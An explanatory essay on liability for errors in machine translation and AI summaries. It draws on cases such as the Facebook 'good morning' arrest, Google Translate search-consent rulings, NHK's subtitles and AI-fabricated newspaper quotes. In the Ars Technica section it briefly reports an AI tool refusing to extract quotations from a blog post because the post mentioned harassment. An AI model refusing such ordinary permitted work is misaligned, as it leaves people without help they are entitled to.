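| Author | Seldom knows of the relay | Yes, if they see the output and can read it | Only a little, by writing plainly | Can only ask for a correction |
| Developer | Knows how the model tends to fail, but not on which text | Seldom sees the output | Can improve the model or restrict its use | Can change the model, but not copies already published |
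| Deployer | Knows what the text is for | Can test the tool on its own texts | Can add a check or do without the tool | Can withdraw the output |
| Reviewer | Knows the usual errors | Yes, with the source, both languages and enough time | Only with the power to stop publication | Seldom |
| Publisher | Knows the audience | Mostly through complaints | Can refuse unchecked text | Can publish a correction |
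| Reader | Knows that errors happen | Seldom | Can check the source before acting | Can report the error |

The author is usually the best judge of whether a relayed text is right, but often has no power to change it. The developer knows the most about the model's weaknesses but never sees most of the texts. In the best-documented cases, the harm depended heavily on what the deployer chose to use the tool for.

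### An arrest over a greeting

In 2017, Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian construction worker's "good morning" post as a threat. His only role was writing the original post. Israeli police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read it (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). The colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" differs by one letter from "hurt them". The bulldozer in his photo made the mistranslation more believable because attackers had used bulldozers before. The police realized the mistake only when they questioned him.

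Facebook could foresee that it would mistranslate some posts, though perhaps not that police would arrest a man because of a mistranslation. The police chose to act on the translation, and they could easily have caught the error by showing the post to a colleague who read Arabic. The harm fell on the man who wrote the post, who spent several hours in custody.

Facebook apologized to the arrested man and his family and said it had taken steps to address that particular error, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that the police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the other details, which came from *Haaretz*. Facebook's apology supports the newspaper's account of the translation, but there is less support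 for the account of how the police used it.

### Consent through Google Translate

American courts have had to decide whether a translation error excuses a police officer who relied on it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but police can search a car without one if the driver freely consents. The US District Court for the District of Kansas issued one of the most detailed rulings in June 2018, in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*.

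Kansas trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora's car at about three in the morning. Wolting typed questions in English into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". The program translated the first as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which translates back to English as "Can I find the car". Cruz-Zamora said "yeah" and "go", and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand.

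The government argued that the mistake was Google's and that Wolting had reasonably relied on the translation. A person who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether a translation is accurate, it said, whether it comes from software or a live interpreter. That is a fair point, but the court focused on how Wolting could have prevented the error. It reasoned that he might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. He had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. The court therefore excluded the drugs as evidence.

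The court also had no way to know what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to. The patrol car's camera recorded his answers, but nobody had saved Wolting's typed questions or the Spanish on the screen. The government had to prove consent, so the missing record counted against it.

A Texas court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) compares it with the Kansas case. The trooper in Texas pointed to his eyes and then to the car as he asked. He had also asked in English, and the driver responded by opening the trunk. Those gestures were evidence of understanding that the translation alone couldn't provide.

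The Pennsylvania case involved a vague question as well as a poor translation. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, Judge Dubow (2021) describes a December 2018 stop in which state trooper Jeremy Hoy and the driver passed a phone with a translation app back and forth. If either man paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and started translating. Some long answers in Spanish came out as short, meaningless English, including "you already see the see a bear for the girl".

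Hoy had a Spanish consent form in his car but didn't use it. He asked through the phone whether he could "see" the luggage, and Carmenates said yes. When Carmenates took out a suitcase, Hoy pointed to a duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. It contained marijuana, and Hoy found about 39 pounds in the bags altogether. Carmenates testified that he had taken "see" literally and hadn't thought he could refuse.

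Even a perfect translation of "see" would have left the same doubt, because Hoy's own word was vague. The court stressed that he knew the app made mistakes, had a better option available and chose an imprecise verb. The trial court excluded the marijuana in 2019, an appeal panel reversed that decision in 2020, and a larger panel of the same court restored the trial court's ruling in December 2021, three years after the search.

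In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*, the translated request correctly used *registrar*, which means to search a car. But the government offered no evidence of the word's meaning, and the judge would not assume it, according to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*. A judge may also admit evidence despite finding the consent invalid. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* describes an October 2021 ruling in which a Pennsylvania judge held that Google Translate was not enough to obtain consent but still let prosecutors use a package of fentanyl as evidence.

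These rulings settle what evidence prosecutors may use in court, but not whether Google owes anyone compensation, since Google was not a party to the prosecutions. In Cruz-Zamora's and Carmenates's cases, the drivers went through an invalid search, and the state lost its main evidence.

### Services with a warning label

In February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, ended its automatic subtitles in all nine languages the same day an employee noticed an error in the Chinese ones, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). The subtitles had called a group of disputed islands the Diaoyu Islands, the name used by China, which claims them. Japan controls the islands and calls them the Senkaku Islands.

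One subtitle read "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", which is correct about who controls the islands and clear to Chinese readers. A translation system is likely to choose "Diaoyu" because it is the usual name in Chinese text. But the subtitles wrongly attributed to NHK the name preferred by the other side in the dispute.

The service produced English subtitles from the broadcast's audio, then used Google's translator to convert them into the other languages in real time, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). This left no time for a reviewer to step in. But NHK could easily have foreseen trouble with this name, and a fixed glossary entry would probably have prevented the error. Google had less reason to prefer either name because it had customers on both sides of the dispute.

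Viewers had seen messages warning that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete. The warnings didn't reveal the error, and NHK looked back and found similar mistakes from the previous four days, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). Viewers who depended on the subtitles probably lost the most, including those who read them in languages unrelated to the dispute. NHK's president said the broadcaster urgently needed its own AI translation system. NHK would then be the developer as well as the deployer, so it could no longer blame Google, but its errors wouldn't necessarily become rarer.

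NHK responded differently to a human broadcast about the same islands in 2024. Four executives returned part of their salaries and one resigned after a radio broadcast said the islands belonged to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan NHK Executive Team Returns Salaries After Broadcast Error*. But NHK's chairman compared that broadcast to a hijacking, so it was a more serious breach than a wrong name in a subtitle. The two cases therefore can't show that organizations are more lenient when software makes the mistake.

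A label also did little to help Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student who had studied radioactive particles left by British atomic bomb tests in Australia. In March 2025 she found that her publisher, Elsevier, had added AI-written questions and answers to her paper's web page. One answer gave the number of measurements as three instead of 51, apparently because the software had mixed up her methods with those of an earlier study she cited. She said she would dismiss a paper in her field that analysed only three samples.

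Elsevier hadn't told her about the text, and she needed several weeks and many messages to get the number corrected, according to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025). Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling her. It said the text came from a short trial with human oversight, was clearly labelled as AI-generated, and included links to sources that encouraged readers to verify it.

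That reply leaves readers to find the error, which they could have done only by comparing the answer with the paper's methods. Williams-Hoffman could spot it immediately, and Elsevier could have shown her the text before publishing it. The error harmed her during the months when a new paper is most likely to attract readers. A colleague told Times Higher Education about similar mistakes in an AI summary of his paper. The journal's editorial department never answered him.

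### Quotations nobody spoke

Newspapers have published AI paraphrases as direct quotations despite having editors, corrections columns and a named writer for most articles. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) describes one case, based on the reporter's own account. Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, was writing about the engineer Scott Shambaugh while he had a fever. Edwards asked an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the post mentioned harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for Shambaugh's words and didn't check it against the blog.

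Futurism reports that Shambaugh himself pointed out that he had never said the words. Ars Technica took the article down two days after publishing it, apologized and later dismissed Edwards. The site said in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that it had found no other cases in Edwards's recent work.

Any editor could have found the error in minutes by checking the public blog post, but would first have needed a reason to look. Edwards was apparently the only person who knew that ChatGPT had handled the quotations, and he said his co-writer had no part in the mistake.

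The *New York Times* took longer to correct a similar error. On April 14, 2026, it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The words were an AI tool's summary of his views. A reader questioned the quote the next day in a social media reply to the reporter, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The newspaper corrected the online article on May 1, after it had also run in print, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

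The correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, identified the AI tool and said the reporter should have checked its output. It also replaced the false quotation with words from a real speech. This is more useful than a silent deletion, because readers who remember the insult can learn that Poilievre didn't use it in that speech. Still, the false version was online for 17 days, even though a reader had flagged it on the second day.

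In another case, the writer treated AI summaries as sources. Peter Vandermeersch, a senior figure at the publisher Mediahuis, put false quotations in 15 of 53 articles, according to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). He said he had summarized reports with AI tools and trusted the results. Mediahuis suspended him. One person he misquoted describes in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) how she searched for where she might have said the words. A freelance journalist, rather than an editor at Mediahuis, uncovered the problem.

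More editing doesn't help much if nobody checks the source. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* still contained 26 faulty quotations after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, as he admits in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of newsroom failures with AI, though it can't show how common they are.

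### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required a deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if both a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) points out that the rule therefore doesn't require a label on all content generated or altered by AI.

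Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act doesn't mention translations or summaries. A summary written by a language model is plainly generated text, so an unreviewed one on a news site should need a disclosure. The same reading covers translations, since the model generates every word in the new language, though a publisher could object that a translation only carries over the author's claims. Article 50(2), which requires developers to add machine-readable marks, exempts systems that give standard editing help or don't substantially change the meaning of their input. Article 50(4) has no such exception for text, so the safer course is to treat unreviewed translations as covered.

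Dubbed voices probably fall under another part of the same paragraph, which requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Act's definition of deepfakes includes synthetic audio that resembles a real person and could pass for authentic. A convincing clone of a speaker's voice could meet that definition. The deepfake requirement has no exception for content that an editor has reviewed.

The rule would have changed little in the cases above, even if they had happened in the EU after August 2026. NHK and Elsevier had already labelled their text. The *New York Times* exercises editorial control and takes responsibility for its articles, so it would probably qualify for the exception. Article 50(4) requires disclosure rather than accuracy and doesn't specify that the reviewer must compare the output with the source. An editor who polishes a translated article without reading the original might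 satisfy the rule and still miss that the word "may" has disappeared.

The exception still gives readers an identifiable party who has accepted responsibility. A publisher that doesn't want a label has to be able to show that somebody reviewed the text.

### Health care and professional standards

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

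A discharge instruction would normally meet at least one of these tests. The rule puts the duty on the hospital or insurer rather than on the developer of the translation tool. This makes sense for preventing errors, because Google doesn't know which of its users' sentences contain doses of medicine. A qualified translator has to show proficiency in writing and understanding both languages and be able to translate accurately and impartially, so a bilingual employee doesn't automatically count as one.

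The translation requirement was still part of the federal regulations at the end of 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 health rule concerning gender identity but left the translation requirement in place. A presidential order in March 2025 made English the official language of the United States and withdrew an older order on services for people with limited English. It didn't repeal the health rule, which the department can change only through a new rulemaking.

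The main general standard for correcting machine translation is ISO 18587, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2017. It covers full post-editing, which is correction to a level comparable with human translation. The post-editor has to compare the output with the source and make sure nothing is missing or added. The standard also sets qualifications, such as a degree in translation or five years of full-time professional experience.

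A post-editor who followed ISO 18587, the standard for post-editing machine translation, would restore a missing "researchers said", because the standard explicitly addresses omissions. But companies choose whether to adopt it, and it doesn't set a minimum time per page. ISO 17100, the standard for ordinary translation services, requires a second person to compare the finished translation with the source. It doesn't cover post-edited machine output, so a client who wants a second reader for such a text should require one in the contract.

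### Defamation by summary

People falsely accused in AI summaries have begun to sue the developers. In the United States, a person suing for defamation must generally show that the defendant made a false and damaging factual statement to someone else and was at least careless about whether it was true. Public figures must also show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

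In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun rights. The output accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the suit, of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the claim, found it was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he knew. It also found that Walters had not shown fault and could not recover damages.

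Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that, according to the company, wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. The case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025. If Wolf River can prove its account, it will have shown, unlike Walters, that readers believed the summary and acted on it.

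*Walters* is a weak basis for assuming that a warning always protects a developer, because only one trial court decided it and the only reader was a sceptical journalist who had the means to check. A newspaper that prints a false AI summary as fact is in a weaker position than OpenAI was. In American law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, and the newspaper's readers don't see ChatGPT's warning.

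### Who should pay

The case for holding the deployer liable starts with its knowledge of the stakes. An old test of negligence, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats a precaution as required when

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a hospital can have each translated instruction checked for $40. One instruction in 100 contains a serious error, the check catches 70% of these, and an uncaught error does $10,000 of harm on average. The check prevents an expected 0.01 × 0.7 × $10,000, or $70, of harm per instruction, so the hospital should pay for it. If only one instruction in 500 has a serious error, the figure is $14, and by this test the hospital needn't.

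Only the deployer is likely to know L. The same model may translate a restaurant menu and dosing instructions for a medicine, and the developer usually can't tell which customers have added a check. The US District Court for the District of Kansas reasoned similarly about Wolting, though under search law rather than negligence law. It accepted that Google Translate might be fine for asking a driver where he was going, but not for asking him to give up a constitutional right.

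Supporters of developer liability focus on P. A developer can make an error less common for all its customers at once, while thousands of deployers would each have to pay for the same checks. The developer also has test results that its customers don't. A small deployer may have little chance of judging the product it uses because, as the government argued in Wolting's defence, a person who doesn't know Spanish can't assess a Spanish translation.

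The EBU, whose audit of AI assistants found frequent sourcing errors, called in July 2026 for AI companies to have enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Its representative argued that these companies put themselves between newsrooms and audiences and hide bylines and editorial principles, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The argument is strongest when a company runs the assistant itself, because no separate deployer chose the use and the broadcaster whose report the assistant misstates had no chance to intervene. It is weaker when a police force uses a general translation tool to obtain consent, because the police chose that use.

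Critics of developer liability argue that developers who had to pay for every mistranslation would withdraw their tools from the smallest languages first, where errors are common and revenue is low. Speakers of those languages would then have no translation. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making developers liable only when they concealed a known weakness or advertised a tool for a use it couldn't handle.

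P and L depend on different parties, so shared liability follows naturally. A court could divide the damages according to fault, or let the injured person collect the full amount from either party and leave the two to divide it between themselves. The second arrangement is better for a patient, who can't see the contract between a hospital and its software supplier and may not know which caused the error. But it can make a party with a small share of the fault pay all the damages if the other has no money.

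The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient harmed by a mistranslated dose might have a claim against the developer, though a court would still have to find the software defective. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, so it wouldn't help someone misquoted in an AI summary.

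### The reviewer who takes the blame

Every rule that relies on human review raises the worry that a person with little control over an automated system may be blamed for its failures, which protects the company that designed or bought it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this problem with the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

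If a reviewer needs five minutes to compare a notice carefully with its original, and the employer assigns 200 notices a day, the work would take almost 17 hours. The reviewer has to skim and will probably miss some errors. When an error causes harm, the employer can point to the reviewer's signature on the notice.

Defenders of naming reviewers reply that someone has to check the output, and that people check more carefully when their name is on it. Naming a reviewer also gives readers and authors someone to contact, which Williams-Hoffman seems not to have had. In civil law the reviewer seldom pays the damages, since employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work. Employer liability answers only part of the objection, because a reviewer can still lose their job and reputation.

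Responsibility for an error should depend on the power to prevent it. A reviewer's signature should count as a review only if the reviewer had the source text, could read both languages, had enough time and was allowed to stop publication. If any of these conditions was not met, the organization should answer for the error as though nobody had checked the text.

By that standard, Edwards had more responsibility than an overloaded reviewer would, because he had the source, could read it and knew an AI tool had handled the text. His illness weakens the case against him, although he wrote that he should have taken a sick day. Ars Technica may also share responsibility, since it had a written policy on AI but apparently no step at which someone compared quotations with their sources.

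Blame can also shift from a person to the software. Vandermeersch, who had decided to work from summaries instead of the reports themselves, wrote that he "fell into the trap of hallucinations". The columnist he misquoted replied that blaming a chatbot offers little accountability. She cites the Irish columnist Fintan O'Toole, who suspected that commercial pressure was behind the enthusiasm for such tools. If he is right, executives who want the same output from fewer people would share the responsibility.

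### Records that make an error traceable

Arguments about fault are hard to settle without a record of what each party saw. An organization that relays important texts could keep such a record for each one.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| A saved copy of the source, with its link and the date | Whether the source has changed since |
| The exact input and instructions | Whether the person asked a vague question or the tool misread a clear one |
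| The model, its version and its settings | Which other texts may contain the same error |
| The output of every step | Whether speech recognition, translation or summarization failed |
| The edited version | Whether a person added the error or missed it |
| The reviewer's name, the texts compared and the time spent | Whether anyone made a real check |
| Corrections, with dates | Who may have read the false version, and for how long |

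In Cruz-Zamora's case, the input and the output were both missing, so the interpreters could only re-enter the question into Google Translate as Wolting remembered it. But the hearing took place almost eight months after the stop, and online translators change, so the later result may differ from what the driver saw. Hoy's phone, by contrast, spoke its translations aloud within range of his car's recorder, so the Pennsylvania court could quote the nonsensical translation about the bear.

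Intermediate text matters most when several systems work in sequence. If NHK had kept both sets of subtitles, an investigator could check whether the English ones said "Senkaku". If they did, the Chinese translation step introduced the other name, and a glossary for that step would be the right remedy. If they didn't, that glossary might never have been triggered.

Recording which version of a translator produced each text makes it possible to find related errors. Suppose an agency discovers that one release of its translator sometimes translates "may not" as giving permission. If the agency recorded the version used for each notice, it might have to recheck only 3,000 of the 100,000 it has published. Otherwise, it would have to recheck them all or wait for complaints.

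Corrections also need to reach people who have already read the error. Elsevier deleted the false number from the page but did not notify anyone who had relied on it. A dated correction with a link to the source, like the one in the *New York Times*, at least lets later readers see what changed. If other outlets or AI systems have copied the text, the publisher also has to contact those outlets and the systems' operators, which it can do only for the copies it knows about.

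Records of patients' instructions or drivers' answers contain private information, so an organization that keeps them has to limit who can read them and delete them after a set period. An employer could also use recorded review times to discipline slow staff, but the same records would protect a reviewer whose employer allowed 30 seconds for a page that needed five minutes.
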